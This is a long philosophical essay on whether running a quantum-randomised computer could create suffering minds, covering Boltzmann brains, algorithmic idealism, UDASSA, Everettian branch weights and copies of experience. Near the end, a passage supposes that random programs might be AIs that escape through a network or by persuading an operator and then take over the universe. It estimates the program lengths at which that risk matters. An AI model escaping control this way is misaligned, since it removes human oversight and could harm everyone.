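Müller imagines a universe with one ordinary Bob, who lives on a planet and remembers a rich life there. The universe also contains about 10^90 thermal fluctuations that are perfect copies of Bob's state *x*. The ordinary Bob will next receive bits *z*, which describe more of the same life. The copies will receive bits *y*, which describe something chaotic, before they disappear. If all copies count equally, Bob should think *y* about 10^90 times as likely as *z*.

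Algorithmic probability favours *z*, because a short program that produces Bob's past also produces an orderly future. A program that switches from order to noise has to specify when. If Bob's record is about 2^50 bits long (an invented figure), that usually takes about 50 bits, so the switch gets roughly 2^-50 of the weight of an orderly continuation. Each particular noisy string gets far less, since the program must also specify the noise. The number of copies, about 2^299, does not enter the calculation.

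Müller also checks whether a clever locator could give the copies more weight. A short locator could scan the universe for any observer's state, but it would almost never produce Bob's. A locator that looked specifically for Bob's state would be too long, because it would have to contain a full description of that state. The program that finds Bob on his planet is fairly short and much more likely to produce *x*, so it dominates the sum.

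A theorem in Müller (2018), *Mind before matter*, supports the same conclusion. It applies to any computable yes-or-no test of an observer's states, such as whether a state is typical of life on a planet. If all the observer's states so far have passed, the probability that the next one fails falls towards zero as the number of states grows. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024) concludes that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are. If so, cosmologists could not reject a model merely because it predicts too many of them.

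### What critics dispute

The theorem concerns algorithmic probability, and it applies to observers only if algorithmic probability governs what they experience, which Müller postulates. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (Sienicki, 2024) separates the proofs from the postulates. In the August 2026 revision, Sienicki withdraws several of the first version's claims as too strong. The proofs show that universal induction learns any computable probabilistic pattern in the long run, and that an observer's data can come to look as if they came from an external world with computable laws.

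These proofs apply to a simplified model in which an observer's state only grows by adding bits, so observers never forget anything. Nobody has yet extended the results to observers who forget. Sienicki therefore describes the advice about Boltzmann brains as a prediction of the theory rather than an established solution for cosmology.

In *Realism about the external world*, published in July 2026, Müller debates the theory with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who believes in an external physical world. McQueen asks what the probabilities are probabilities of. If a self jumps from one state to the next like a soul, then after an operation that puts the two halves of a brain into different bodies, the self must end up in one body and leave the other without a self. If a self is only a bundle of connected states, something has to connect them. Continuity in space and time usually connects such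 states, but Müller's states are not in space or time.

Müller answers that his theory needs no selves and takes the question "What will happen to me next?" as basic. He adds that physicists use quantum probabilities successfully without agreeing on what they mean. But he concedes that the interpretation of his own probabilities needs more work, because other people cannot generally check them by repeating an experiment.

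McQueen's other objection concerns the unconscious parts of a state. Müller has used the example of an insect crawling over the edge of a table. Its nervous system contains signs of the edge even if the insect is unaware of it. A Boltzmann brain's state might also contain signs of the chaos around it. Disintegration would then be a predictable continuation of that state, and its probability would not be small.

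Müller replies that a typical Boltzmann brain has almost no correlation with its surroundings. The most common fluctuations are those with the highest entropy that still contain the brain, and in these the rest of the matter is independent of it. This is a good answer to arguments from the number of Boltzmann brains, because most of them are uncorrelated. It is less helpful to a person who wonders whether their own unconscious state is one of the exceptions. The theory ties the person's future to their whole state, but they know only the conscious part. Müller accepts that the theory has to say more about how such a person should form expectations.

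### The same problem without any Boltzmann brains

In an appendix to their machine learning paper *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue that the Boltzmann brain problem does not come from cosmology. They show that a person who starts with equal weights on all possibilities cannot learn anything about the future. For example, if all 256 possible contents of an eight-bit memory are equally likely and the first seven bits turn out to be ones, the eighth is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Someone who reasoned about the whole world this way would expect all order to dissolve at any moment, even in a universe with no Boltzmann brains.

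They then give the person more and more help. In one version the person knows the laws of physics, and in another the person can choose them, as long as entropy never decreases. In the most generous version, the person also starts with a gigabyte of memory in a known state. The person can make some measurements, but their beliefs can never be more than a gigabyte away from complete disorder. This is less than 10^-13 joules per kelvin, far too little to establish that there is any large-scale order outside.

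Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that we need a prior that favours some possibilities over others, and that with a universal prior even observers who know their universe is full of Boltzmann brains will reason as ordinary observers. The counting argument proves that equal weights prevent learning, but not that the universal prior is the right replacement, since any prior that gives a high probability to order continuing would also avoid the problem. David Wolpert and colleagues prefer a prior based on partial information about the Big Bang and the present day. Ebtekar and colleagues object that nobody can directly observe the state of the universe at either time.

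None of this counts against equal weights for the contents of Deutsch's memory, because the randomiser physically produces them.

### Expecting pain and counting sufferers

Even if Bob should expect his ordinary life to continue, anyone who believes in an external world can still say that there are 10^90 other brains and that many of them are terrified, since Bob's expectations do not reduce their number. Müller also leaves out brains that vanish before they receive a single new bit, because they don't affect what an observer should expect next. These brains could still add to the amount of suffering, since a brain might be in pain for its only moment.

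Müller would reject the count, because on his view an observer is a state and the brains merely represent that state in various places. A supporter of UDASSA would accept that the brains exist but give them very little measure. Sienicki warns against drawing moral conclusions from the theory alone, because a law about which states are likely to follow does not determine whose welfare matters.

The number of sufferers causes a further difficulty if the universe is eternal. There may then be infinitely many suffering Boltzmann brains, and an infinite number plus one is the same infinite number. If we judged actions by the total number of sufferers, even deliberate torture would make no difference. To evaluate an act, we need the difference it makes:

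added measure = measure of suffering if you act − measure of suffering if you do not

Under many-worlds, too, almost every physically possible arrangement of matter already has some branch weight, however small. Suffering programs therefore have some weight before the machine is switched on, and switching it on can increase that weight.

### Coffee, noisy brains and random memories

Some of Deutsch's readers have asked why running the computer should be any different from stirring a cup of coffee, which also rearranges matter at random and which nobody considers a crime. One answer is that the coffee is already close to maximum disorder, and its molecules keep moving whether or not anyone stirs them. If the chance that the cup contains a Boltzmann brain is *q* before stirring, it is still about *q* afterwards, so stirring adds almost no measure.

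The chance *q* is also much smaller than the corresponding chance for the computer. One gram of water contains about 10^23 atoms. If a one-gram brain had to fix just one bit about the position of each atom, *q* would be around 2^-(10^23). The computer's chance is around 2^-(8 × 10^8), because Turing's conversing program has 8 × 10^8 bits and the hardware supplies everything else.

The effect of randomising the computer's memory depends on what the memory held before. If it held only zeros and would have run harmlessly, randomising it adds the full share *p* of suffering contents. If it was already random, randomising it again adds nothing. If it held a simulation of someone being tortured, randomising it would almost certainly end the torture, and if it held a happy person, randomising it would almost certainly destroy them. These comparisons assume that somebody runs the machine either way.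 If the machine would otherwise stay off, running random contents adds *p* even if the memory was already random.

Quantum noise might also turn an existing happy brain miserable, but this is far less likely than one would estimate from the few bits that differ between the two states. Neurons are large, so noise would have to push a huge number of particles in the same direction to flip even one. For this reason, the person who proposed that ordinary brains are at much greater risk than the computer withdrew the argument, which was that noise would need to change only the bits that differ, while a random memory has to supply every bit of a mind.

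However, brains are also noisy for ordinary reasons, and many people become depressed without a quantum accident. Anyone who wants to reduce suffering has a high chance of helping some of them, which is a much better use of time than worrying about the switch. Deutsch's machine is also not wholly new, because some existing computers generate random numbers from quantum noise, and a glitch could make one of them execute those numbers as a program.

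### Looking through a window

The comparisons so far assume that running a program causes suffering. A commenter on *Computation Hazards* questions this, arguing that if every possible universe exists, simulated people exist whether or not we simulate them. Running the program is then like looking at them through a window, and looking away does not end their pain. Another commenter defends the idea without appealing to other universes. On this view, a program and its input determine everything that will happen to the simulated person, so the relations that make up the person's suffering hold as a matter of mathematics, and we only learn about them by running the program.

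Müller reaches a similar conclusion in *Law without law*. He considers a simulation of Alice, a guinea pig about to undergo a painful procedure. He thinks running the simulation "merely displays" her world if it is closed, meaning that no information enters from outside except random bits. Her chance of suffering depends on the mathematical process, which is the same whether or not anybody runs it. If programmers talk to Alice or intervene in her world, their choices affect what she is likely to experience, and torturing her is wrong. Deutsch's computer is closed in this sense, so on this view the answer to his question is "innocent".

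The window argument needs a larger reality than many-worlds provides, since many-worlds contains only what the Schrödinger equation allows, not every universe that someone could describe. The argument also excuses much more than random programs. Someone could write a program to torture a person, run it in a sealed box, and claim to be only observing. Müller accepts that running such a program would be ethically unproblematic. Those who find that incredible have a reason to doubt the postulate that leads to it.

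Even if everything exists, some things may exist to a greater degree. Another participant in the discussion of *Computation Hazards* suggests that complex universes may run every program in order of length, so that simple universes get most of their "real-ness" from being simulated. In that case each run would add some real-ness. The commenter who proposed the window had already asked whether a thousand runs would add a thousand times as much, and whether saving one run on a thousand disks would do the same. UDASSA seems to imply that the disks count, since a locator can read a pattern from a disk as well as from a processor. That would be hard to reconcile with Deutsch's view that a recording of a person is not a person.

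### How much measure the machine adds

To calculate what a run adds under UDASSA, suppose the shortest program for a certain suffering mind has 1,000,000 bits, both on the reference universal machine and on Deutsch's computer. When we compared a brain with a cup of coffee earlier, we assumed 7,340 bits for generating our world and reading an experience from a brain in it. We can use the same figure for the computer, ignoring any bits needed to select a history in which somebody built it.

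| Where the experience comes from | Bits | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The mind's program, without our world | 1,000,000 | 2^-1,000,000 |
| Deutsch's computer with random contents | 7,340 + 1,000,000 | 2^-1,007,340 |
| The same computer with the mind loaded on purpose | 7,340 | 2^-7,340 |

The mind has the first of these measures whether or not anyone presses the switch. For the random computer, the locator must also pick out the history in which the memory begins with the right million bits, which adds those bits to the 7,340. Pressing the switch therefore raises the mind's measure by one part in 2^7,340. This proportion doesn't depend on the program's length, because both measures include that length. For random contents, the window argument is almost right under UDASSA, since nearly all of the mind's measure exists anyway.

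It is completely wrong for a mind that somebody loads on purpose. The locator then does not need to specify an unusual history, and the run adds 2^992,660 times as much measure as the mind had before.

A tiny proportional increase does not prove that pressing the switch is harmless, since punching a stranger also adds almost nothing to all the pain in existence. To decide what to do, we should compare the switch with other events in our world, such as one person's headache. With the same figure, the headache has a measure of 2^-7,340. Dividing the random computer's contribution by this number gives 2^-1,000,000, which is the mind's share of the memory contents. The factor for finding our world cancels out, leaving the original product, *p* × *S*.

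## Whether suffering of small measure matters less

Multiplying *p* by *S* makes a torture with a branch weight of 2^-500 matter 2^500 times less than a torture that happens in every branch. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, the question of whether to discount suffering this way concerns real victims. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) argues that, given our best current physics, no alternative to many-worlds is empirically adequate.

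### What a weight of 2^-500 could mean

Suppose a quantum randomiser fills a 500-bit memory, and exactly one of the 2^500 possible contents runs a program in which someone is tortured. That content has a branch weight of 2^-500, or about 3 × 10^-151. If the torture amounts to a million units of suffering, multiplying by the branch weight gives about 3 × 10^-145 units. People who accept this result can interpret it in different ways.

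They may mean that 2^-500 is the probability that the torture occurs. This is correct if only one outcome happens, and then there will almost certainly be no victim. Under many-worlds the torture is certain to occur, so 2^-500 must be the probability of something else. After the randomiser has run, but before the operator looks at the screen, she does not know which branch she is in, and 2^-500 could be her probability of being in the victim's branch. According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, much recent work bases Everettian probability on this short period of uncertainty. Some events leave no such period, because the observer learns of the outcome (or dies of it) as soon as the branching happens.

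Others treat the weight as an amount of existence. The torture happens, but there is only 2^-500 as much of it as if it happened in every branch. *Everett's Multiverse and the World as Wavefunction* (2019) describes a concrete version of this idea that Deutsch once proposed. He imagined an infinite set of identical universes, and a measurement that sends a proportion of them, equal to the branch weight, to each outcome. A small weight then means fewer victims. But "proportion" has no strict meaning for an infinite set, and Deutsch seems to have chosen the measure because it gives the Born rule's probabilities.

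The weight could also be how much the operator cares about the victim. On this view the victim exists as fully as anyone else, so the operator needs a reason for giving the victim an importance of only 2^-500 in her decisions.

The product is the same in every case, but the operator should react differently when she looks at the screen and sees gibberish.

| What 2^-500 measures | Does anyone suffer? | What the gibberish tells the operator |
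|---|---|---|
| Probability that the torture occurs | Almost certainly not | Nobody suffered |
| Amount of existence | Yes, but there is very little of the suffering | The victim is in another branch |
| Degree of caring | Yes, as much as in any torture | The victim is in another branch, and she gave them little weight |

### Deriving the weights from rational choice

The best-known argument for weighting tries to show that a rational person who knows the amplitudes, but has no concept of probability, will still weight outcomes by their squared amplitudes. Deutsch (1999), in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, considers games whose payoffs depend on a quantum measurement, and makes four assumptions about the player:

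1. Preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
2. Payoffs are additive, so two separate payoffs are worth the same as one payoff of their sum.
3. Games are substitutable, so replacing part of a game with another game of equal value does not change the value of the whole.
4. If one player pays whatever the other receives, the values of their two roles add up to zero (the zero-sum rule).

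Suppose a fair quantum bit pays a player 10 units on 0 and 2 units on 1, and call the value of this game V. The banker who makes these payments receives −10 or −2, so her role is worth −V. If she also receives 12 units whatever the outcome, she ends up with 2 on 0 and 10 on 1, and by additivity her role is worth 12 − V. This is the player's game with the payoffs exchanged, and because the two amplitudes are equal, Deutsch treats it as the same game. So V = 12 − V, and V is 6, the ordinary average of the two payoffs.

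To handle unequal weights, we divide the outcomes into parts of equal weight. The biased bit from Deutsch's randomiser has weights of 0.36 and 0.64, or 9/25 and 16/25. Using a second quantum system, we can divide the outcome 0 into nine parts and the outcome 1 into sixteen, all of equal weight. Averaging over the 25 parts then gives 0 a weight of 0.36 and 1 a weight of 0.64. Weights that are not fractions lie between fractions as close as we like, which fixes their values too. In the 500-bit memory, a loss of *S* in one branch and nothing in the others makes the game worth −*S* / 2^500, which matches the expected-suffering formula.

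A person who judges every game by its worst payoff would disagree. She values the player's role at 2 and the banker's at −10, which add up to −8 instead of the 0 that the zero-sum rule requires. Someone who thinks that no weight is small enough to excuse creating a torture victim reasons similarly, and can reject the rule instead of accepting the conclusion. Deutsch admits that applying ordinary decision theory to a quantum world is a substantive assumption.

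Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999), in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*, objected that the derivation contains hidden probabilistic assumptions. David Wallace later identified a tacit assumption, which he called Measurement Neutrality, that a rational player does not care how a quantity is measured, provided that the state, the quantity and the payoffs are the same. The exchange of payoffs depends on this assumption. Suppose the apparatus measures another 20 fair bits whenever it finds a 1. The outcome 1 then occupies about a million branches and the outcome 0 only one. Anyone who counts branches would want the larger payoff on 1, and so would not consider the two games equal.

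Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, replaces the tacit assumption with explicit ones. An agent's preferences between acts depend only on the quantum states they produce. Her plans must be consistent over time, so she should now prefer whatever all her later selves will prefer. She must also accept *branching indifference*, which means not caring about branching itself if every new branch contains the same reward. These assumptions work together in a choice between a prize on 0 and the same prize on 1, where both outcomes have equal weight. If somebody erases every record of the bit after awarding the prize, the two bets leave exactly the same quantum state, so the agent must value them equally.

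Wallace defends branching indifference by arguing that there is no real branching structure below a certain level of detail. If so, there is no exact number of branches to care about. Wilson also defends this premise in *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) finds the mathematics mostly correct but objects that the proof also applies branching indifference to erasures, where the reason for it is unclear. It also objects that Wallace never explains why an agent's preferences in one branch should not depend on what she knows about other branches. An operator who worries about victims in other branches has such preferences. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) objects that one assumption in an earlier version of the proof, called Equivalence, already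 amounts to the Born rule.

The derivations are strongest against people who want to use different weights for their own bets. They are much weaker against people who care how many victims there are, because the axioms assume that this number does not matter.

### Caring about every future self

Many people think decision theory applies only to uncertain outcomes, and there may be no uncertainty in a branching world. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, imagines Alice, who is about to measure a particle's spin. Alice knows that one continuation of her will see "up" and another will see "down". No further fact determines which of them is really Alice, so she has nothing left to be uncertain about.

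Greaves argues that decision theory still applies. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is that future people have the right connections to you. Alice therefore has the same reason to care about both successors as anyone has to care about a single future self. The numbers in Deutsch's theorem then measure how much she should care about each branch, which is why people call them a *caring measure*.

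Greaves acknowledges a drawback of this solution. Without uncertainty, she no longer sees a good justification for Measurement Neutrality. She recommends accepting as a basic principle that a rational Everettian cares about future branches in proportion to their weights. The derivation then shows that caring this way is coherent, but it cannot persuade someone who cares differently.

She also explains why Everettians cannot ignore weights altogether. Suppose physicists measure 1,000 biased bits and find 640 ones, as quantum mechanics predicts. Under many-worlds, other branches contain records with 500 ones, or none. The physicists' record supports quantum mechanics only if high-weight records count for more than low-weight ones. Anyone who gives weight no role therefore loses the evidence for quantum mechanics, and with it the reason to believe that the victim's branch exists.

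But a person can use weights to assess evidence and still refuse to use them to assess harm. Greaves's principle is about a person's own successors, and the victim in the random memory is not a successor of the operator. Alice may accept pain in a low-measure branch in exchange for pleasure in a high-measure one, since both belong to her future. The victim receives only the pain and had no earlier self who could have accepted the exchange. A natural reply is that if I weight my own future pains by measure, it would be strange to weight yours differently. This seems right for ordinary risks, such as those that drivers impose on pedestrians. For branches, it depends on whether a low-measure branch is more like an unlikely event or a distant place.

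The idea of caring about successors also requires an account of personal identity. Qureshi-Hurst (2025), in *Many Worlds and Narratives of Personal Identity*, examines personal identity in a universe that branches many times a second. *Many worlds and moral responsibility* (2024) makes the more radical argument that many-worlds throws into question both a continuing self and freedom of action, which moral responsibility requires. If nobody is responsible for anything, pressing the switch can still be harmful, but "the worst crime ever committed" is the wrong description.

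Deutsch later told the economist Tyler Cowen, in an interview for Conversations with Tyler (2021), that the multiverse leads to the same rational decisions as ordinary decision theory with randomness, because the proportion of worlds in which something happens serves as its probability. He added that if something happens in very few worlds, it should not affect his decisions at all. That goes further than his theorem, under which a harm with a small weight still counts a little. Ignoring small probabilities is a separate rule that needs its own defence.

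### The victim does not feel the weight

The physicist Lev Vaidman accepts that some worlds are larger than others, but notes that he does not experience the measure of his existence, and that lights look just as bright to him however small it is. The torture victim in the thin branch therefore feels the same pain as a victim in a thick one. If the badness of pain depends only on how it feels, a small measure does not make it less bad.

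Our own branch is probably very thin and our experiences are not faint, so it is hard to avoid this conclusion by supposing that people in thin branches have faint experiences, or none. Suppose a woman measures 500 fair quantum bits, writes down the results and then hits her thumb with a hammer. Relative to the moment before the first measurement, her branch has weight 2^-500, the same as the torture victim's, but her thumb hurts just as much as it would have before the measurements.

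Defenders of weighting reply that measure is a way of counting experiences, not a feature of any single experience. Utilitarians multiply the badness of a headache by the number of people who have it, and nobody's headache feels worse because others have one too. Likewise, all 2^500 versions of the woman hit their thumbs, with a total weight of 1, while only one version of the random memory runs the torture. Her own decisions should depend on how much of her future contains a harm, and a factor that applies equally to her whole future cancels out.

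This is a good answer to the case of the thumb. It is less convincing for the torture, because we normally count each victim as at least one person, and it is not obvious how the one complete victim in the thin branch can count as 2^-500 of a person. Deutsch's set of identical universes would explain it, since a thick branch would contain more people than a thin one. But the equations of quantum mechanics do not require a thick branch to consist of many identical thin ones.

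A related objection is that a person's moral worth should not depend on where they are. Most utilitarians deny that suffering matters less if it is far away, and a branch seems to be another kind of place. Defenders of discounting reply that branch weights, unlike distances, already guide rational betting. But betting concerns what the bettor will observe, while the moral question concerns what somebody else undergoes, and nobody can test a moral weight by checking predictions. Some defenders also say that ethics would become unrecognisable if we did not discount thin branches, but that only shows that the discount is convenient.

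Price, who wrote the most prominent criticism of the decision-theoretic argument, thinks that many-worlds gives people something new to care about, the fate of successors who are all equally real. He finds it unconscionable to create a successor who dies in a plane crash so that another can enjoy a few days on a beach. Papineau and Rowe (2023) report in *The MWI and Distributive Justice* that Wallace answered that this reaction might be reasonable but gives no reason to change the weights. Someone who is shocked that the crash really happens can treat it as a worse outcome, or the holiday as less valuable. This reply does not change much for the torture, since treating it as a thousand times worse because it certainly happens raises the product from 2^-500 × *S* to about 2^-490 × *S*.

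Papineau and Rowe accept Wallace's answer but find a case in which Everettians should choose differently from other people. Ann has six units of pain, Bill has four, and there is one dose of medicine. Giving it to Ann relieves six units. A quantum lottery that gives Ann a 60% chance and Bill a 40% chance relieves only 5.2 on average (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4). If there is only one world, Papineau and Rowe see no point in the lottery, because a chance of medicine does Bill no good if he loses. Under many-worlds, one of Bill's successors receives the medicine, and the gain in fairness may be worth the loss of 0.8 units of relief.

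If they are right, the value of an act depends on how benefits and harms are spread across branches, as well as on the sum of each branch's suffering multiplied by its weight. The torture victim suffers all the harm of pressing the switch and gets nothing in return, which looks like an extreme case of unfairness. But Papineau and Rowe share out the medicine in proportion to branch weight, so on their approach the victim's claim to fairness may also be proportional to the weight of the victim's branch, and therefore tiny.

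### Counting every branch equally

People who reject weighting need another way to combine what happens in different branches. The simplest is to count every branch equally, but this has absurd consequences for ordinary choices. *Ethics in Many Worlds* describes a case in which every world splits into ten each day. Somebody can have five hours at a spa today or two hours in ten days' time, at the same price and with no lasting effects. Common sense favours five hours today. But in ten days there will be 10^10 worlds for each one that exists now, so the later visit produces 2 × 10^10 hours of pleasure in total. Equal counting therefore makes the later visit far better. In this case, it makes every pleasure and pain count ten times as much if it happens a day later.

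Counting branches without weights would also give people a strange way to do good. If life is worth living on balance, someone in a basement could multiply the number of good lives each time they measured the spin of an atom. With weights, splitting a world into ten leaves the total unchanged, because each new branch has a tenth of the original weight. The two-hour visit then counts as two hours and the five-hour visit as five.

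Equal counting does not even condemn pressing Deutsch's switch, because it counts the torture as a full torture but also counts all the other branches that the randomiser creates. If life in those branches is good on balance, then on this view pressing the switch multiplies that good by almost 2^500 and may be the best thing anyone has ever done. Equal counting also needs a definite number of branches, but there is none on the usual account of how branches form.

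A critic of weighting can avoid these results by not adding up branches. The philosopher David Pearce recommends driving "ultracautiously" because every accident that can happen does happen in some branch, and we should minimise the number of branches in which we injure anyone. This advice also relies on the number of branches, or on their weight if that is what "number" means here. Vinding, in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, doubts that many-worlds requires extreme caution, since someone who wants to minimise expected suffering has the same reason to drive carefully whether or not many-worlds is true.

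One could instead hold that some evils are so terrible that no good can outweigh them, however little weight their branch has. According to *Many Worlds and the Problems of Evil*, Qureshi-Hurst holds a view of this kind and thinks that the quantum multiverse makes such evils a greater problem. This is a possible view about whether reality as a whole is good, but it gives little guidance about the switch, because such horrors already exist in some branch whether or not anyone presses it. A critic who says that pressing it makes things worse has to say how much evil it adds, and branch weight is the obvious measure.

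### A universal measure of care

The same dispute arises when the measure is a universal prior. Suppose two people are in equal pain, but the shortest program for one person's experience is 500 bits longer. UDASSA gives that person 2^-500 times the measure of the other. In a comment on Christiano's version of the theory, Dai asked whether such a measure is an objective fact about how much each observer-moment exists, or only reflects how much we care about it. He was undecided. He called the first view UDASSA and the second updateless decision theory with a *universal measure of care*.

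If measure is an amount of existence, the person with the longer program has less of it and so suffers less in total, and anyone who gives both people equal weight is mistaken about the facts. If measure is how much someone cares about each person, those who give both equal weight have different values, and the length of the program is no evidence that the pain matters less.

Dai also saw no reason why care should follow the simplest rule. Many people on the forum where he commented believe that human values are complex, meaning that no short formula captures everything people care about. If so, program length might influence how much we care without determining it exactly. A person could then refuse the coin toss that would shut down a simulation on the thick computer, even if moving the simulation to a thin computer would reduce its measure just as much.

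This freedom makes the measure of care more plausible as a description of what people value, but less useful as an argument. If the operator may give extra weight to an accidental mind because it is in agony, the complexity of its program does not show that she should ignore it. She may not be able to care equally about everyone, since infinitely many equal weights have no finite total. But even if some weights must be smaller, the smallest need not go to people with long programs.

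Another commenter disliked how the theory treats copies. Ten people who differ by only four bits would receive about as much total weight as ten people with nothing in common, although most of us would prefer the second group to exist. A measure of care could give additional copies less weight or, at the extreme, give a second copy of an experience no weight.

### Copies of the same suffering

On this limiting view, which Bostrom calls Unification, two brains in exactly the same conscious state share one experience. On Duplication, which he defends, they have two experiences that feel the same. Both views are compatible with there being either one person or two.

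Unification would make the randomised computer harmless if every experience it could produce also occurs elsewhere. Bostrom notes that in an infinite universe, random local processes have some chance of producing any given human brain state, so every such state will exist somewhere with probability one. The same reasoning applies to other randomised computers and the programs they run. The victim in the 500-bit memory would then have the same experience as a victim who exists anyway, and pressing the switch would add no suffering.

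Bostrom regards this as a reason to reject Unification. The same argument would excuse deliberate torture, because an exact copy of the victim's experience would exist whatever the torturer did, and it would imply that nobody could cause pain or pleasure at all. He also finds it odd that, under Unification, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that exists nowhere else, and stop two minutes later, when it enters a state that some distant brain has already been in.

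Duplication implies that an act can create a new pain, but not that the pain makes the universe as a whole worse. Knutzen argues in *Every History* that if the universe is infinite and every history that the laws of nature allow is actual, nothing we do changes the moral quality of the whole. He concludes that principles about promoting value must apply to some limited part of the world. With such a limit, a supporter of Duplication can condemn the torturer for the pain he causes nearby. A supporter of Unification could try to adopt the same limit and ignore distant copies, but she would need to explain why a distant copy stops a nearby brain from having an experience of its own.

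Bostrom's other argument is that our observations would not be good evidence if identical experiences merged into one. The background radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvins. In a large enough universe, a few unlucky observers will measure 3.1 kelvins because of some error. Our reading of 2.7 is good evidence because far more observers get that reading if it is correct. If identical experiences merged, the number of observers would make no difference. There are presumably as many different ways to experience reading 3.1 as 2.7, so neither reading would be more common.

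A similar argument applies to quantum amplitudes. Every possible record of the 1,000 biased bits exists in some branch, and almost all contain about 500 ones. If experiences existed either fully or not at all, each record would count once and we should expect to see about 500 ones. Experimenters see about 640, so amplitude seems to determine how much of an experience there is, not just whether it occurs.

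This is strong evidence against treating all experiences that exist as equally typical, but it is not decisive against Unification. A supporter could count identical experiences within a branch as one and still give that experience the weight of all the branches that contain it. Pressing the switch could then add suffering by increasing an experience's weight. However, if space is infinite in every branch, the experience already occurs in all of them, so its weight cannot rise. The argument from amplitudes also starts from what we should expect to observe, so it needs an extra premise to support any conclusion about how much someone's pain matters.

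### Fractions of an experience

If copying a mind creates a second experience, the second one should appear at some stage of the copying. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious program. An engineer slides a thin sheet of insulation along the middle of every wire and component, then pulls the two halves apart. Bostrom thinks the second mind appears when the insulation goes in. Before that, current could get around a blockage in one half of a wire by crossing to the other, so the halves could not compute independently. UDASSA, by contrast, keeps the total measure the same when the computer splits.

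Insulating only part of the circuit could duplicate part of the experience. The components could also be unreliable. Suppose each logic gate gives the right output 99% of the time. If a program needs 10,000 gate operations, the chance of no errors is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10^-44. Bostrom asks how much experience there is in a run that happens to finish without an error.

A computer with perfectly reliable gates produces one complete experience. He thinks a computer whose gates output pure noise produces none, even if they happen to output the right sequence. Since we can change one computer into the other by tiny steps, any sharp cut-off would be arbitrary. He therefore suggests that the quantity of experience falls gradually as the gates become less reliable, so that a run might contain 0.85 of a mind. Pain in such a run would feel exactly the same, but there would be less of it, just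 as there is less pain when one person feels it than when two people do.

Such fractions arise when the machine is unreliable. In Deutsch's thought experiment, the randomness comes before the program starts, and the processor in the branch of weight 2^-500 is as reliable as in any other branch. By Bostrom's standard, the victim in that branch therefore has one whole experience of torture, so the fractions don't help explain how that suffering could have an amount of existence below one.

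## Whether the size of the suffering can offset its small measure

Suppose suffering of size *S* in a share *p* of the memory contents counts as *p* × *S*. Even if *p* is tiny, the product may be large, because *S* may be enormous. Each bit we add to a program halves its share of the memory contents, so *p* × *S* stays the same only if each extra bit also doubles *S*.

Such doubling conflicts with the second step of the quick reply to Deutsch, which is that nothing people care about grows exponentially with the length of a program. The first step put the share of minds in agony below 2^-500. If a mind in agony is as bad as the loss of a billion dollars, or about 2^30 dollars, the expected loss is 2^30 × 2^-500 = 2^-470 dollars, which is about 3 × 10^-142 dollars. Replacing the billion dollars with a year's output of the world economy, about 10^14 dollars, only raises the power of 2 from -470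 to about -453. The reply fails only if a random program could cause harm on a vastly larger scale.

### A sealed machine

A sealed machine has no network connection and no screen, so whatever its programs do stays inside it. Suppose it has *N* bits of memory and runs for *T* steps, and let *s* be the most suffering that one bit can contribute in one step. The whole memory then contributes at most *s* × *N* in each step and *s* × *N* × *T* in the whole run. If a share *p* of the contents suffer, the expected suffering is at most

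*p* × *s* × *N* × *T*

For a terabyte of memory and a day at a billion steps a second, *N* × *T* is about 7 × 10^26, or 2^89. An absurdly high value of *s* would have every bit suffer as much in each step as a person would in 80 years (2.5 × 10^9 seconds) of torture. The limit is then *p* times about 2^120 seconds of torture. For a share *p* of 2^-500, this is 5 × 10^-115 seconds, and for 2^-400, the rough figure for networks of ten neurons, it is 7 × 10^-85 seconds. Doubling the memory or the running time doubles the limit, but adding one bit to the program cancels the increase.

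The proof assumes that each bit can add at most a fixed amount of suffering. This would be false if a program stored the strength of its pain as a number and that number were the amount of suffering. A thousand bits can store any number up to 2^1,000, so a large enough memory could then offset any share, however small. But changing the number from a million to a trillion may change nothing else the program does, and it is hard to see why it would increase the suffering. If suffering instead depended on connections between pairs of bits, it would grow with the square of the memory. That would also break the assumption, but it would raise the limit for a terabyte by only 43 bits.

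The limit is also of little use if every physical operation involves a little suffering, because *p* is then close to one.

### Programs that act on the outside world

Another of Deutsch's readers objected that the largest harms would happen outside the machine. Some random programs are artificial intelligences able to escape and rearrange the universe to suit whatever goals they have. This reader expected such programs to dominate the sum. They would need a way out, such as a network connection or an operator they could persuade. If they had one, the machine's memory and running time would no longer limit the suffering, although physics presumably still would.

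If we use Lloyd's 10^120 operations as a stand-in for the physical limit and assume that one second of human-like experience requires 10^15 of them, the worst outcome is 10^105 seconds of agony. That is about 2^349 seconds, so for a program of 349 bits, the expected harm (its share multiplied by the harm) is about one second of agony. At 500 bits, the expected harm is about 3 × 10^-46 seconds. At 300 bits, it is about 5 × 10^14 seconds, or 16 million years.

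| Change to the assumptions | Break-even length in bits |
|---|---|
| None | 349 |
| The universe allows 10^150 operations | 448 |
| A second of experience takes 10^20 operations | 332 |
| The agony is a million times as bad as human agony | 369 |
| Only one in a million of these programs causes agony | 329 |
| An expected harm has to reach a year to matter | 324 |

Even huge changes in these assumptions move the break-even length by at most about 100 bits. The length of the program is far more uncertain. If taking over the universe needs a program as long as Turing's estimate of 800 million bits, then no break-even length in the table is nearly long enough for the objection to work. The lengths in the table also represent the combined share of all such programs.

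349 bits, or about 44 typed characters, are too few to specify an intelligence that could conquer the universe, but a short program might start an evolutionary process that leads to one. In the experiments with random programs, self-copying required only about 25 bits to be right by chance. If a typical replicator of this kind eventually evolved into something that could fill the universe with agony, the expected harm would be about 3 × 10^97 seconds. The main obstacle is time, since evolution on Earth's scale would take an ordinary computer more than 10^25 years.

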